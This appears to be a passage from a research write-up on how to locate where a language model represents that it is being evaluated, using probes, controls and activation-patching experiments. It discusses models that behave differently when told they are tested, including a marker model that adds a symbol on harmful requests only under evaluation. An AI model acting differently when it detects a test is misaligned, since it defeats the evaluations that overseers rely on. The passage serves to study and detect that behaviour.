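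As in the earlier example with framing sentences, the two cues should have the same number of tokens, and everything after them should be identical, including invisible characters. Noël's code checks that the task text is identical byte for byte.

Varying the wording of the cue is more useful than adding tasks. In Noël's experiments, when the wording stayed the same, a direction from a single task was almost identical to the direction from the full set of tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.9925. Noël also estimated a reliability coefficient for comparing models, where 1 means that differences in score reflect only differences between the models. With one wording and one set of tasks, it was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would have raised it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine or ten wordings, if the models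 really differ as much as published scores suggest. Comparing positions within one model may need fewer, but a study would have to use more than one wording to find out.

Random directions and directions learned from randomly swapped labels will understate what a meaningless probe can score unless they go through the same search over layers and positions as the real probe. Donnelly and colleagues applied the same search over layers to their 12 unrelated directions.

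The search for a position and layer needs a separate dataset. Donnelly and colleagues chose each probe's layer using reasoning from the original model, then kept that choice fixed. No prompt appeared in both the training and selection data. For their best probe, the chosen layer was 51 at the assistant header but 25 at the start of the reasoning. Gilg and colleagues chose the token position and layer on held-out data and kept 1,000 tasks for the final test.

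With 64 layers and 11 positions, each probe has 704 possible combinations of layer and position. On 100 evaluation prompts and 100 ordinary prompts, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 100 independent useless probes would score about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the 704 combinations amount to far fewer independent attempts, but readers can't judge the risk unless the study reports how many combinations it tried. Random starting points also count as attempts. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and selected one on validation data. The probe that scored best on the test data was often much better than the selected one, so choosing on the test data would often have inflated the result substantially.

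### An experiment to find where the fact is stored

These controls can show where the fact "this is a test" is decodable. To find out whether the model uses that information at those positions, a study has to change the vectors there and measure a behaviour that differs between tests and real use.

The marker model from Donnelly and colleagues is a good place to start because its behavior changes so much with the system prompt. On harmful requests from HarmBench, it adds the section sign 94.3% of the time when the system prompt says it is being evaluated, and never when the prompt says it isn't. Researchers probing it would need to rewrite the two statements to have the same number of tokens, produce about ten such pairs, and put the same tasks and template after each statement.

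A model that is told it is being tested may store that statement differently from a conclusion it reaches itself. A second set of prompts should therefore only imply a test, for example with an invented web address in one version and a plausible one in the other. The marker model reacts weakly to such cues, so this part needs an ordinary model and another measure. Aranguri, at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a measure that requires no training, the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" at a given point in its reasoning.

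For Kimi K2.5, this probability separated a safety benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning. It reached 0.79 with one sampled response, whereas counting explicit remarks about testing levelled off at 0.75 even with 100. Calculating the probability for thousands of patched runs would take little compute, and it can detect small changes. But it measures what the model is likely to write, so it should be used alongside a measure of behaviour such as refusal.

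For the interventions, divide the positions into six groups:

| Group | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | BOS token, opening template tokens, early sinks | placebo |
| Cue | the words that differ | positive control |
| Later content | words of the task | candidate store |
| Later delimiters | punctuation, line breaks and sinks after the cue | candidate store |
| Turn boundary | template tokens before the reply, except the last | candidate store |
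| Last position | final token of the prompt | store or next-word choice |

The first intervention is activation patching from the "test" version into the "live" version, one group at a time. Copy the vectors at the chosen layer and every later one, since otherwise the patched positions could read the original cue again in the next layer. If $B$ is the average behaviour, such as the share of replies with the marker, the effect of patching a set of positions $S$ is

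$$E(S) = \frac{B_{\text{patched}}(S) - B_{\text{live}}}{B_{\text{test}} - B_{\text{live}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model behaved as it does in the test version. With 400 prompts and the marker rates above, an effect of 0.1 would raise the rate from 0% to about 9%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Patching the positions before the cue must have no effect, and patching every position at every layer must give an effect of 1. If either check fails, the code or the prompts contain a mistake.

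Six groups of positions have 63 combinations, few enough to test them all. Joint patches are essential because a model can keep several copies of a fact. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a small version of this design, patching the tokens of a question, then filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, then both. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), layer 18's attention seemed unimportant at any single position but made a major contribution when the researchers patched all tokens together.

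The second intervention, mean substitution, replaces the vector at each position in the group with that position's average over equal numbers of test and live prompts. If the group's information about the test matters, this should reduce the difference between the two versions. If it instead damages both versions and lowers performance on unrelated tasks, the model needs normal vectors at those positions for some other reason.

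Researchers can't expect different ways of removing a token's influence to give the same result. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares two interventions on the BOS token of a robot-control model. Setting the token's value vector to zero changed the robot's actions by a median of 0.238 on the paper's scale. Blocking attention to the token, which spread its attention weight over the other positions, changed them by only 0.036.

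A third test removes information and then restores part of it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses this test to study how a model rates its confidence in an answer. It replaces the answer's tokens with averages, which removes the information the rating depends on, then restores the original vector at one later position, such as the line break after the answer, with a neighbouring position as a control. For evaluation awareness, researchers could average out the cue and restore only the delimiters or the turn boundary. If the test behaviour returned, the restored vectors would be enough to produce it without the cue.

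Each patch also needs a control for the effect of the swap itself. One option is to copy the vector from another live prompt with different wording, which should leave the behaviour unchanged. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) sets its success criteria before the experiment. A patch must shift the model's preference between two answers by more than a fixed amount when a constraint applies, and by no more than that amount when none does. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) adds a patch at the first layer, where the answer position should not yet hold the relevant information, and finds almost no effect.

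The table shows how to interpret the main patterns, assuming that the placebo and positive controls worked.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A probe succeeds at delimiters, but no patch or substitution there matters, even with other groups | The fact is decodable there, but the measured behaviour doesn't depend on it |
| Patching the delimiters changes behaviour, and averaging them reduces the difference | The model uses information about the test stored at delimiters |
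| Delimiters and turn boundary matter only together | The model keeps copies in both places |
| The turn boundary matters, and the effect lasts when the first words of the reply are fixed | The boundary holds information that the rest of the reply uses |
| Only the last position matters, and the effect disappears when the first words are fixed | That position mainly holds the choice of the next word |
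| Only the cue and later content words matter | The model reads the fact from content positions when it needs it |
| Averaging a sink harms both versions equally, and patching it does nothing | The model needs the sink, but not for information about the test |
| A patch works only between prompts with the same wording | The position stores the wording of the cue, not a general fact about testing |

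The second row would still leave open whether the delimiters hold the fact itself or a decision based on it, such as a plan to add the marker. Measuring two unrelated behaviours that both depend on the test would help distinguish these, because a stored fact should affect both behaviours and a stored decision only one.

The experiment also needs several models, including large ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for where models store the rhyme they plan for the next line of a poem. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break between the two lines changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases, but patching the comma just before it had almost no effect. The line-break patch had no effect in smaller Gemma 3 models, and its effect was no larger than noise in four Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. An experiment on a single model, or on only one kind of delimiter, could easily have missed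 the effect.
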